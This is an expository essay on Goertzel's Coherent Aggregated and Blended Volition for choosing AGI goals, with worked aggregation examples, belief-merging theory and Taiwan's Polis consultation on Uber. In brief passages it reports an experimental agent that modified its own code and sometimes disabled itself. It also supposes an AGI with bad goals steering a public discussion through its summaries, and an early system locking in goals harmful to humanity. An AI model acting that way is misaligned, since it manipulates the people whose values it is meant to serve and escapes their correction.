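Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) takes people's current goals and beliefs and searches for a single set that is close to everyone's and makes sense as a whole. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel admits that this is "rather boring" compared with predicting what people would want if they were wiser. But researchers could try it on simple software agents whose goals and beliefs they write in elementary logic. An example with three people and three propositions is enough to show most of the difficulties.

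### Goals and beliefs together

Goertzel calls a "goal and belief set" a "gobs" (plural "gobses"). He groups goals with beliefs because what a goal means in practice usually depends on beliefs. Two anglers may both want to keep a lake healthy, but one believes pike are ruining it and wants them killed, while the other believes pike keep down the number of smaller fish and wants to protect them. An AI that compared only their stated goals would count them as agreeing.

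A gobs (goal and belief set) doesn't have to be consistent, and a person can hold several to different degrees. For example, a nurse might think about death differently on the ward than at her mother's bedside.

To say that one gobs is close to another, the AI needs a measure of distance, which Goertzel calls a gobs metric. If each gobs is a list of yes-or-no answers, the simplest measure is the Hamming distance:

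$$d(g,h) = \text{the number of propositions on which } g \text{ and } h \text{ differ}$$

Counting the propositions on which people differ gives every disagreement the same weight, but people consider some disagreements more important than others. Two Christians who disagree only about infant baptism differ by one proposition. Some believers would call their views practically identical, while others would put them in separate churches.

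Goertzel expected people to differ less about distances than about goals and beliefs. If they still differed too much, the AI could search for a compact distance measure close to the ones people use. But comparing distance measures requires another distance measure, which someone has to choose, and Goertzel thought going any further would be overkill.

### The four criteria

CAV looks for a gobs that does well on four criteria at once. Each one excludes something that the other three might let through.

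| Criterion | What the AI might adopt without it |
|---|---|
| Logical consistency | A list of popular goals that contradict one another |
| Compactness | A huge list of special cases with no principle behind it |
| Average similarity to people's own gobses | A tidy theory that nobody holds |
| Evidence for the beliefs | A popular superstition |

Goertzel described the search in words and gave no formula. One way to write it is to give each candidate gobs $g$ a score:

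$$\text{score}(g) = w_L L(g) + w_C C(g) + w_S \,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(g, g_i) + w_E E(g)$$

$L$, $C$ and $E$ stand for consistency, compactness and evidence, and $s(g, g_i)$ is the similarity between the candidate and the gobs of person $i$. The weights $w$ set the trade-offs between the criteria.

Goertzel left open whether to use weights at all. The AI could instead look for a Pareto optimum, a gobs that no other gobs beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. This avoids having to agree on weights, but it usually leaves many candidates. For example, the most popular gobs may be slightly contradictory and the most elegant one slightly unpopular. Both can be Pareto optima, so somebody must still choose between them.

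The AI also can't score every possible gobs, because fifty yes-or-no propositions allow more than $10^{15}$ of them. It needs an algorithm that looks for high-scoring gobses without trying them all, and such algorithms can get stuck on a good one and miss a better one. Two algorithms that settle on different gobses would give the AI different goals.

### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose Ana, Bilal and Chen have to decide what an AI should do about work. Let $p$ be the claim "work gives most people a sense of purpose" and $q$ the claim "the AI should leave jobs to people".

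| | $p$ | If $p$, then $q$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bilal | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three people has consistent views. Bilal thinks people should be free of work even if they lose something by it. Chen thinks most people get no purpose from their jobs, but that if they did, the AI should leave those jobs alone. The majority views, however, contradict each other. They are that work gives people a purpose, that the AI should leave jobs to people if it does, and that the AI shouldn't leave jobs to people.

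In elementary logic, "if $p$, then $q$" is false only when $p$ is true and $q$ is false, so there are only four consistent sets of answers. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, their distances from the three people's answers are as follows.

| Candidate | From Ana | From Bilal | From Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), Ana's view | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,0,0), Bilal's view | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0,1,0), Chen's view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
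| (0,1,1), nobody's view | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (1,1,0), the inconsistent majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The contradictory majority view is the closest to the group, and CAV doesn't automatically exclude it, because consistency is only one of four criteria. Suppose a consistent gobs scores 1 for consistency and an inconsistent one scores 0, and similarity is the share of propositions on which two gobses agree. The majority view then has an average similarity of 6/9, and each person's own view has 5/9. Compactness and evidence aside, the AI will reject the majority view only if consistency has more than a ninth of the weight of similarity.

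That still leaves a three-way tie. If good studies found that work gives most people a purpose, that would count against Chen's view, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between Ana and Bilal, who agree about the facts and differ about what the AI should do.

Compactness might separate their views, but neither Ana nor Bilal should accept the result, because the AI's policy on everyone's work would depend on how somebody had worded a question. "$p$ and $q$" determines all of Ana's answers and "$p$ and not $q$" determines all of Bilal's, so Ana's view is shorter by one "not". If the question had been whether the AI should *take over* people's jobs, Bilal's view would have been shorter.

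Compactness would be a more useful criterion in a realistic gobs with thousands of entries. Ana's answer might follow from a general principle about protecting what gives people purpose, which would also cover families and religions, while Bilal's might need an exception. Even then, the AI needs a language in which to measure length, and Goertzel lists the choice of language among the questions CAV leaves open.

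### Why no voting rule solves the problem

Legal scholars found this problem before AI researchers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a court case from Kornhauser and Sager. A defendant is liable if his contract forbade an action and he did it. Two of the three judges think the contract forbade it, and two think he did it, but only one thinks both. If the court votes on each condition separately, he is liable, but if it votes on the verdict, he isn't. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to take a common position on connected questions.

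In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved the first theorem showing that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Franz Dietrich and List later considered rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule accepts any combination of consistent individual views.
- It always returns a view that is consistent and answers every question.
- It decides each proposition only by looking at what people think of that proposition.
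- It adopts whatever everyone agrees on.

They proved that, for sufficiently connected propositions, the only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, which copy one person's views. The propositions that Ana, Bilal and Chen disagree about are connected enough for this result to apply.

The theorem does not apply to CAV because CAV violates its third condition. CAV compares whole gobses, so what people think about the AI's job policy can affect what the AI concludes about work and purpose. Some rule of this kind is unavoidable, odd as it may seem, if the result must be consistent and there is to be no dictator.

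Another way to break the third condition is to settle the propositions in a fixed order and let earlier decisions limit later ones. If the group first votes on $p$ and on "if $p$, then $q$", it must accept $q$ and ends up with Ana's view. If it starts with $p$ and $q$, it gets Bilal's view, and if it starts with "if $p$, then $q$" and $q$, it gets Chen's. Whoever sets the order therefore decides whose view wins. CAV has no such order, although its settings can affect the result in a similar way.

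The group could also leave a question open. An AI that accepted $p$ and took no position on jobs would contradict no majority view, and CEV would probably do much the same by declining to act. Goertzel didn't say whether a gobs must answer every question. But he wanted CAV to supply an AI's goals, and an AI that runs much of the economy can hardly avoid affecting jobs.

Majority voting avoids this problem and gives consistent results if people can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. People's political views sometimes fit this pattern. Ana, Bilal and Chen can't form such a line, because each proposition separates a different one of them from the other two. All three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

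### The choice of average

Computer scientists have studied something very like CAV under the name of belief merging, which combines conflicting databases or experts' opinions into one consistent set. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015), in *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, give the general form. The computer works out how far each candidate $\omega$ is from each person's beliefs $K_i$, and then uses a function $f$ to turn those distances into one:

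$$d(\omega, E) = f\big(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\big)$$

Belief merging returns the nearest candidate that satisfies fixed constraints, or several candidates if they tie. Researchers have also proposed merging goals and norms this way. It requires consistency and usually assumes that all sources are equally reliable, so it covers two of Goertzel's criteria but leaves out evidence and compactness.

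The choice of $f$ is partly a choice about fairness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two of three friends want to buy an acquaintance a book and take her out to dinner, and the third wants to do neither. They do both under a rule that minimises total dissatisfaction, but only one under a rule that spreads dissatisfaction evenly, which leaves each of the three disappointed about one thing.

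The same choice arises in CAV when the AI averages people's distances. Suppose that a search over four yes-or-no questions has come down to two gobses, X and Y. X matches everything that Dana and Emil believe, but contradicts Farah on all four questions. Y differs from Dana and Emil on two questions each and from Farah on one. (Dana and Emil each have no opinion on one question, which is why X can suit them both perfectly.)

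| | Dana | Emil | Farah | Mean distance | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

X wins on the plain mean and Y wins on the mean of squares, which gives large distances more weight. Goertzel suggested raising the distances to some power before averaging them. In this example, the winner changes from X to Y when that power passes about 1.27, but nobody has strong moral intuitions about whether it should be 1.2 or 1.3.

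Raising the distances to a higher power gives minorities more protection, but a large enough majority can still win. If the distances are squared, Farah gets her way against up to three people like Dana but loses to four. If the AI considers only the person furthest away, Y wins even against eight billion people like Dana, which gives one eccentric a great deal of power.

Formal standards of rationality don't settle how to combine the distances, so the AI's builders would have to choose on moral grounds. A well-known list of nine postulates for belief merging requires, for example, that the result be consistent and that it favour neither of two conflicting sources. Everaere and colleagues report that the plain sum of distances meets all nine, and so does the sum of their squares or of any higher power.

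None of these averages accounts for how much people care about each goal, an issue Ed Porter raised in a comment on Goertzel's post. Another commenter, David Hart, guessed that Goertzel meant to include this, since OpenCog already tracks how important each item in its memory is. Goertzel agreed that the issue mattered but left it for a longer write-up. CAV could give more weight to each person's more important goals when calculating distance, but it would then have to compare how strongly different people feel, which is as hard for CAV as it is for CEV.

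### How preference training handles disagreement

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of people who disagree, and one widely used method is much simpler than CAV. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A program then gives each answer a score $r$, chosen so that the scores predict the comparisons as well as possible:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

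The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A scores about 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same if everyone were undecided and chose A six times out of ten. The score is therefore the same whether the public is divided or undecided, even though a divided public might want two different assistants and an undecided one might be happy with either answer.

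The method also hides contradictions that CAV has to deal with. Suppose that one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Scores can't form a cycle, so the program gives all three answers the same score. The result is consistent, but none of the three people thinks the answers are equally good.

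Preference training's great advantage is that it works on real people at scale. But it doesn't account for why people prefer an answer, so someone who likes an answer because of a factual mistake counts as much as someone who checked it. CAV's evidence criterion is meant to catch such mistakes.

### What happens when beliefs are repaired one at a time

Goertzel had a practical reason to search for a nearby gobs instead of improving people's beliefs step by step. In some experiments with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the system OpenCog uses to reason about uncertain beliefs, he started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repeatedly replaced one belief with another that fitted the rest better. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed close to it.

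For example, Nadia trusts the mayor but reads that he has taken a bribe. She resolves the conflict by ceasing to trust him. This clashes with her trust in his deputy, who vouched for him, so she stops trusting the deputy too. She then stops trusting the local judge, who vouched for the deputy, and the priest, who vouched for the judge. If each new conflict is a little weaker than the last, every step makes her beliefs more consistent, and she ends up trusting nobody in town. She could have made her beliefs consistent with one change, by deciding that the story was false.

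CEV also improves people step by step. Goertzel concluded that this process might end up far from anything people now believe, or never settle on a result, even where CAV's search had a reasonably good solution.

The experiments are weak evidence for this. Goertzel said that repairing beliefs in PLN is not exactly the same as CEV, and he gave no figures for how often it went astray. The PLN repairs aimed for consistency, while CEV also adds knowledge. If the mayor really did take a bribe and the others covered for him, Nadia's many revisions have brought her closer to the truth. CAV counts distance from the starting point as a fault, while CEV permits it but lets the AI do less with the result.

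They do show that a process can stop changing without having found the best place to stop. There is a mathematical condition under which this worry disappears, and Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, uses it to study how an AGI revises its own goals. A revision process $F$ is a contraction if it always brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion:

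$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\, d(x, y), \qquad c < 1$$

Repeating a contraction leads to the same end point from any starting point. The end point is never further from the start than the length of the first step divided by $1 - c$. That limit is twice the first step if $c$ is 0.5, and a hundred times the first step if $c$ is 0.99.

Nadia's revisions aren't a contraction, because she could settle on either trusting everyone or trusting no one. Maria's aren't either, because her settled wishes depend on whether she learns about her brother's fraud before or after her character improves. Nobody knows whether most people's reflection is more like theirs or more like a contraction.

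### Bob Jones and the Martians

In Goertzel and Pitt's example, Bob Jones wants to kill Martians but hopes to be nonviolent. CEV drops his wish to kill because of that hope, while CAV drops it because the wish is presumably rare and fits badly with humanity's other goals.

CAV's reason is easier to check, since it requires no prediction of what Bob would become. It also works if Bob has no wish to be nonviolent and is proud of hating Martians. But it depends heavily on how many people share his goal. If a share $r$ of humanity wants the Martians dead, a gobs that includes this goal agrees with a share $r$ of people on that point, and one that rejects it agrees with $1 - r$. Similarity therefore counts strongly against the goal when $r$ is 2%, but in its favour when $r$ is 60%.

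The other criteria might not protect the Martians. "Don't kill anyone" is more compact than "don't kill anyone except Martians", but only by two words, and the longer rule is still consistent. Evidence would help if people wanted the Martians dead because they falsely believed Martians were about to invade. If they just hated Martians, there would be no false belief to correct.

CAV also penalizes good ideas when they are rare. In a society where almost everyone accepts slavery, CAV treats the first abolitionist much like Bob Jones, as someone with an unusual goal that conflicts with what most people want. CEV can in principle distinguish them, because it considers whether other people would come to agree with her if they knew more and thought longer. This is a strong reason to want some extrapolation, even though extrapolation is uncertain.

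### Prejudices that many people share

Goertzel conceded that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad aspects than CEV would. He thought this made it feel "more human".

He wanted CAV to change as people changed, but an AI that acts on today's prejudices may make them harder to outgrow. If most people think girls don't need much schooling, and a very powerful AI arranges the world accordingly, fewer girls will learn enough to argue against that view. Updating the AI's goals every year won't help much if the AI is already influencing what people will think the next year.

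Goertzel's post was partly a response to Roko Mijic, who had listed properties that a superintelligence's goals should have. One was reflection, meaning that people's preferences get examined and revised. Goertzel granted that CAV doesn't include it, but suggested a mild version in which the AI compares candidates with the views people hold when they are feeling reflective, and ignores what they think in a rage or a manic episode. He also liked the idea of teaching people to reflect more before CAV is applied.

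Both suggestions would remove some impulsive cruelty, but many prejudices are held calmly. A landowner who considers his labourers a lower form of life may never have felt angry about it, and an hour's quiet reflection might only give him more reasons to believe it.

Porter doubted that anyone could usefully combine humanity's wishes until society became more collectively intelligent. Goertzel thought an AGI running CAV could come up with something valuable right away. He replied that, despite people's many apparent disagreements, common human gobses are "actually pretty damn similar" compared with all the other possible ones. This is a good reason to expect CAV to rule out goals like maximizing paperclips. It is less help in resolving the disagreement between Ana and Bilal, who want opposite things for everybody's job even though their gobses are nearly identical by that standard.

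### Who chooses the settings

Before CAV can run, someone must choose a kind of average, a language for measuring compactness, a logic for testing consistency, a theory of evidence, a way to trade off the criteria, and a search algorithm. Goertzel called these free parameters "a feature not a bug". He saw CAV as a general approach that thoughtful people or AGIs could use to produce a family of human-friendly goal systems, and he expected different groups to argue for different settings.

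He also suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone described it as precisely. Later attempts to specify CEV support his suspicion. June Ku's program has to weight a person's possible future selves, and Leake and Persson hadn't decided how to combine the scores from their competing hypotheses.

CEV has the same problem. Someone who knows roughly what people believe could calculate which settings favour their own side and then defend those settings on principle, as Farah's friends might defend squares. One precaution would be to fix the settings before anyone collects the data. Another would be to run the search with many reasonable settings and give the AI only the goals that turn up nearly every time, which would make CAV more cautious and more like CEV.

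Goertzel pointed out that CAV doesn't require a single AI, so people could build several with different settings. That would suit goals that can coexist, but if one AI leaves jobs to people and another takes over those jobs, people will still lose them.

### Getting the data

A complete version of CAV requires knowing what everyone wants and believes. Goertzel thought this might become feasible once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it without surgery, which he hoped would happen within a few decades. Tim Tyler, another reader, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before the scanners.

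Goertzel replied that an AGI with a general wish to please people might develop the scanners itself and then implement CAV. Tyler objected that this assumed a solution to the problem CAV was supposed to solve, since the difficult part is building an AGI that already has the right goals. Goertzel agreed that building a reasonably benevolent AGI the first time was the hard problem and said he had spent most of his research energy on it for 14 years. On this account, CAV refines the goals of an AGI that is already fairly safe.

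Surveys could replace the scans, but they might give a different answer. Everaere and colleagues compared two procedures. In one, a computer merges everything that people believe and then derives the group's answers to some questions. In the other, people answer the questions and the computer combines their answers. Even when both procedures meet standard conditions of rationality, their results can contradict each other, because a questionnaire leaves out beliefs that would have affected the merger.

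The two procedures can match exactly if the questionnaire covers every possible state of the world. Even thirty basic propositions would require more than a billion questions. Researchers would still learn something about CAV from a prototype that used ordinary surveys, but they couldn't assume that scanning everybody's brain would confirm its results.

### Safety and stable goals

CAV has no proof of safety, and in 2012 Goertzel and Pitt gave several reasons to doubt that any such proposal could be proved safe. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of what is good for people, which moral philosophers have failed to agree on. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, someone would also have to formalise the physical world, even though there is no complete theory of physics.

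Goertzel continued to work on whether an AGI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself. In his 2024 paper, he doubts that copying any particular set of human goals into an AGI would produce something coherent, because human values are ambiguous and keep changing. He proposes giving the AGI "metagoals", goals about how to manage its other goals. One kind aims to keep those goals stable, while another lets them change at a moderate pace, which is close to his earlier hope that CAV would evolve along with humanity. He doesn't claim that metagoals are guaranteed to work.

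Goertzel had also become more sympathetic to CEV. He thought an AGI would come fairly close to it if it worked closely with diverse communities of people to revise its values until they were consistent with one another. In this version, people would go through the process of growing up themselves, which answers his earlier complaint that CEV skips that process and goes straight to the result.

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Goertzel said he had convinced himself mathematically that a system above a certain level of intelligence could keep beneficial goals with high probability. Such a system could simulate the effects of a change to its own code before making it. He couldn't show the same for systems about as intelligent as people, because they can't model themselves and the world well enough. His team's experimental agent,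 OmegaClaw, used to modify itself directly and sometimes disabled itself. It now tries changes on a copy first.

This gap in the argument matters because every superintelligence that people build will presumably pass through that earlier stage. Shapira worried that an early system might settle into goals that are horrible for humanity and then keep them. Goertzel thought the main obstacle to a proof was the lack of a workable formal model of the human world. Stability would also preserve any errors in the goals CAV produced, so the choice of weights and averages matters more the better this research goes.

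### Keeping contradictions instead of resolving them

CAV tries to minimise contradiction, but Goertzel later became more interested in reasoning with it. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction lets you prove anything. From the majority's contradictory view about work, an AI could derive that it should leave jobs to people, that it shouldn't, and any other conclusion, however unrelated. People hold contradictory beliefs without drawing conclusions like these. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (Goertzel, 2020) uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't prove everything. In the version he uses, a statement can be true, false, both or neither.

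He showed that averaging these values over many situations yields the truth values that PLN already used. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes the result as a pair of numbers, $(w^+, w^-)$, for the evidence for and against a statement. A statement with (0.9, 0.9) has strong evidence on both sides, while one with (0.1, 0.1) has hardly any evidence. A single probability might be 50% in both cases, but an AI should probably look for a compromise in the first and more facts in the second.

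This would give CAV a finer measure of consistency than the yes-or-no score that Ana, Bilal and Chen received. The AI could record that the group is in conflict about jobs and still reason sensibly about everything else.

Goertzel goes further in *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, arguing against forcing real dilemmas into a single optimisation target, as CAV's score does. His example is David, whose husband Carl has decided to radically enhance his own mind. David doesn't want to be enhanced, but he doesn't want to lose his marriage either. Carl points out that almost nobody who has been enhanced regrets it. David can't tell whether this is a good reason to do it or just a sign that enhancement changes what people care about. The same uncertainty makes it hard to trust an extrapolated self.

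Goertzel proposes that an AGI look at such a case from four perspectives. Each combines a stronger or weaker sense of separate identity with an attitude of either acceptance or active compassion. The AGI keeps the evidence both for and against from each perspective. It then prefers actions on which the perspectives reinforce one another, which Goertzel calls resonance, and recognises that in some dilemmas no action will have much resonance.

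This describes David's situation better than a single number would. But the AGI still has to act, and it chooses by comparing the resonance of each action, so the designers must decide how to score evidence and which perspectives to include. For example, if David's AGI companion had a fifth perspective focused mainly on keeping promises, it might give him different advice about Carl.

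## How Coherent Blended Volition has people work out shared values together

In Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), people with very different outlooks imagine possible futures together and talk to find values they can all accept as a guide for an AGI. CAV leaves that search to an algorithm. Taiwan tried something similar to CBV in 2015, during a dispute about Uber, and researchers have since tested whether AI can help groups like these agree.

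### From an average to a blend

Goertzel and Pitt dropped the word "aggregated" because readers took it to mean "averaged", understandably, since average similarity to people's existing views is one of CAV's four criteria. The new name draws on Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who described in 2002 how people form new concepts by blending old ones. A blend keeps a few key parts of each ingredient and drops the rest. It is compact and resembles everything that went into it, but it is also a new whole. For example, a houseboat combines the living quarters of a house with the hull of a boat, rather than averaging the two.

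Suppose a town has to decide how many hours a day its AI should teach the children. Ruth wants six and Omar wants none, so the average of their answers is three. A compromise might have the AI teach mathematics and people teach every other subject, so that Ruth and Omar each gain something and give something up.

Then Ruth and Omar talk about their reasons. Ruth had terrible teachers, and she cares most that no child should depend on luck for a good education. Omar thinks children should learn from adults who know them and will still know them in twenty years. They arrive at a blend in which the AI coaches parents and teachers in the evening, who then teach the children the next day.

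| | Hours a child spends with the AI | What survives of the two views |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | Half of Ruth's number |
| Compromise | 1, for mathematics | One subject for Ruth, the rest for Omar |
| Blend | 0 | Good teaching for every child, from adults who know them |

The blend gives exactly the number of hours Omar first asked for, so no formula could find it by looking for a middle number of hours. CAV might find it, because it compares people's reasons as well as their demands, but only if somebody had already listed "the AI coaches the adults" as a possibility. People can add new possibilities by talking with each other.

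### Who has to accept the blend

Ruth might still refuse. If the adults in her town teach badly even with coaching, the blend gives up what she cares about most. Goertzel and Pitt leave that judgement to her. When everybody has to live with a blend, they wrote, everybody has to agree that it captures enough of the essence of their own view. Let $a_i(B)$ be how much of their view party $i$ finds in blend $B$, and let $t_i$ be the least they will settle for. The condition is then

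$$a_i(B) \ge t_i \quad \text{for every party } i$$

The notation is only an illustration, but it shows how this condition differs from an average. An average can rise because the majority is delighted, even if a minority gets nothing, whereas under the condition the majority's delight can't make up for anyone's refusal.

People can also accept a blend without agreeing with it. Omar may still believe that the town would be better off without the AI. LessWrong's entry on CBV describes a solution "with which no human would disagree", which is a much stronger requirement than the paper's.

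Even the weaker demand becomes hard to meet as the number of parties grows. If each party has an independent 95% chance of accepting, ten parties will all accept about 60% of the time, and a hundred about 0.6% of the time. Goertzel and Pitt also wrote that the parties must agree "to some extent" and that the blend should be "broadly acceptable", so they might have tolerated a few refusals, though they didn't say how many. Treating communities as single parties would make unanimity more realistic, but then someone would have to decide who speaks for each community.

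### Imagining futures together

Goertzel and Pitt thought the internet of 2012 was badly suited to working out shared values. People used it to find others who shared their interests, search engines showed them what they already liked, and tweets were limited to 140 characters. CBV needs people who would not normally meet to talk at length about difficult subjects, including how they feel about them.

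Goertzel and Pitt modeled the process on a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems*, in which opponents explore possible futures together in great detail. Ruth and Omar might work through an ordinary Tuesday in 2040 rather than debate whether machines should teach. They might ask who notices that a child can't read, or what happens when her parents and the AI disagree about evolution. Goertzel and Pitt expected people to form emotional bonds during the process and let go of abstract ideas that had kept them apart. They also expected the process to produce blends that nobody with a single point of view would have thought of.

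Their example of success is South Africa, where the method helped end apartheid peacefully. This shows that bitter opponents can do this kind of work. It is weaker evidence that the work produces agreement, because apartheid also faced sanctions, strikes and decades of resistance, and there is no way to know how the transition would have gone without the scenarios.

The Delphi method, which forecasters and policymakers already used, is easier to scale. Anonymous experts send in their views, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond to the summary in another round. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AGI could act as facilitator for a far larger panel, choose participants because their views differ, and pick out the conflicts for the next round. It could also moderate ordinary online discussions and remove insults so that people would feel safe saying what they thought. It might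 rely on a profile of each person's beliefs for routine questions and bring people together for contentious ones.

These methods don't fit together as neatly as the paper implies. Delphi keeps people anonymous, which stops them from deferring to the most eminent person on the panel. But scenario work is supposed to succeed partly because people get to know one another. A designer has to balance anonymity against familiarity, and Goertzel and Pitt gave no advice on how to do that.

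Goertzel and Pitt also left the order of events unclear. The blend is supposed to supply the top-level goals of the first powerful AGIs, yet an AGI may be needed to produce it. If that AGI already has bad goals, it can influence the discussion through its summaries. They saw that the timing was tight, and wanted tools for deep discussion to advance together with AGI, and both to advance faster than computing hardware and programming tools. They admitted that this would be hard, because hardware and programming tools attracted far more money and attention than AGI did.

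In the meantime, researchers could use more ordinary sources of information, such as asking people about their values or recording their reactions to hypothetical cases. In 2007 the New Zealand police let the public help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki, and Goertzel and Pitt thought similar software might gather material for an AGI's goals. They did not set out a procedure, and they called their subsection on practical methods "musings". They also did not explain how to tell when a discussion is finished, or how to turn a paragraph that people have accepted into goals that a machine will interpret as those people do.

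### People instead of a program

Goertzel and Pitt found CEV moving as a vision, but doubted that anyone could program it in a compellingly right way. There are many ways to write the program, and choosing one would take a long series of subtle human judgements. They thought people should make those judgements together, in the open, and that better internet tools for this would be easier to build than software that extrapolates volitions.

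Goertzel and Pitt expected a deep enough discussion to include much of the extrapolation in CEV. Participants learn new facts, take time to think, and influence one another, which covers a good part of Yudkowsky's "knew more" and "grown up farther together". In CEV a program predicts how people would change, whereas in CBV they actually change. This addresses Goertzel's worry about an AI that tells Fred what he really wants. If a discussion leads Fred to doubt his reasons for marrying Susie, he has reached that doubt himself, and he can reject anything the others propose.

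But people can't take the process very far, because they have only a few weekends and their characters change little in that time. In Yudkowsky's terms, CBV can reach short-distance conclusions and perhaps some at medium distance. A discussion group will miss answers that take fifty years of moral growth to reach, which an accurate extrapolation would find. In return, people can check CBV's result by asking the participants.

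The complaint about judgement calls also applies to CBV. Someone has to choose the participants, write the opening question and decide which futures to explore. Those choices are easier to see than a setting inside a program, as the Taiwanese case shows, but they can matter just as much.

### Taiwan's argument about Uber

Uber provided more than 15 million trips in Taiwan between 2013 and early 2017, according to company figures in FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017). The transport ministry regarded it as an unlicensed taxi business. The government took the dispute to vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers from g0v, a network of civic programmers, had begun building after a minister asked them for help at a hackathon in December 2014.

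One of those programmers was Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* excerpts a 2016 article in which Tang called the outcome vTaiwan's "coherent blended volition". Tang explained that vTaiwan's existing process didn't work for Uber, because the process drew its legitimacy from all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing.

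The consultation used Polis, a program in which people write short comments and vote on one another's. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng reconstructed the month-long poll day by day from the platform's data. They count 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* puts the number of participants at 3,000.

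Each participant's votes form a row in a large table. Polis compresses the rows into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike appear close together, and then divides the people into $k$ groups. The standard method, called k-means, chooses the groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s position on the map and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$. The method always returns $k$ groups, even if the people are spread out evenly with no gaps between them.

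Once it has groups, Polis can look for comments that people in all of them support. Suppose two groups are the same size. Everyone in the first group and 36% of the second support one comment, while 65% of each group support another. The first comment wins on total votes, by 68% to 65%. If the program multiplies the two groups' shares, the second wins by 0.42 to 0.36, because multiplication penalises a comment that either group dislikes. According to the poll's instructions, preserved on the page *UberX 自用車載客*, the system was meant to find diverse groups and shared opinions and was not a headcount.

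This partly answers the objection that the participants were few and self-selected. They made up about one in 13,500 people in Taiwan, and organisers had recruited many of them through Facebook advertisements. A small sample can still reveal most of the arguments people make, but it can't show how many people hold each view, and it misses a view if nobody who holds it takes part. The average participant also voted on only 27 of the 196 comments, so 95% support for a statement meant 95% of the people who voted on it.

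### Did opponents move towards each other?

Tang's article reports that four groups of participants merged into two in the first few days. In one, 75% wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, and in the other, 77% preferred Uber to a taxi when they weren't in a hurry. Polis displayed the most popular statements first, which gave participants a reason to write things that more people could support. A week later the first group had apparently softened its position to a call for the ministry to crack down on unlicensed vehicles, with 87% support. Finally a participant proposed that the government should use the dispute to make taxis as good as Uber, and 95% of people across the groups agreed.

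Moats and Tseng's list of comments makes the softening look less impressive. Comment number 5, which a moderator wrote on 30 June, two weeks before voting opened, appears to be the same milder statement. The demand to cancel the registration came later, on 16 July. People in the first group may still have moved towards the milder view, but they hadn't drafted it in response to their opponents.

The moderator influenced the poll in other ways too. Moats and Tseng describe how the moderator reworded some comments and deleted others, possibly because they were too long. The opening question asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms, which invites a yes-or-no answer. The comment with the most negative votes urged the government to suspend Uber and said citizens didn't need to give their opinions. People who opposed the consultation itself could say so only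 by taking part in it, where they were bound to be outvoted.

Moats and Tseng doubt that there were two camps. Polis's map shows a single broad spectrum with two poles, and many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked its prices or its flexible work. Polis had divided everyone into two groups by the third day, slightly before the comments turned into praise and criticism of Uber. Showing people two camps may have encouraged them to take sides, but Moats and Tseng can't tell whether it did. Their own maps also leave out negative votes, which would make the public look less divided than it was. They suggest that the software could always show at least three groups.

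The poll also lacked the part of CBV that Goertzel and Pitt cared about most, which is people working out their values together. Polis doesn't allow replies, which keeps out insults but also prevents people from questioning each other. Participants had to write each comment as an independent opinion, starting with "I feel". The statement with 95% support is useful common ground, but it leaves open whether Uber should be legal, which a blend would have had to settle.

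### From agreement to law

The participants got closer to a blend at a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Tang recalled that its agenda was about ten statements with at least 85% agreement. When the organisers presented the joint recommendations, they admitted that some conflicted with each other, as majority views can.

Shareable reports that 1,875 people attended, most of them presumably online. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. The taxi drivers' association was willing to work with UberTAXI, Uber's service for licensed taxis. Taiwan Taxi, the largest fleet, offered better service in return for fares that could rise with demand.

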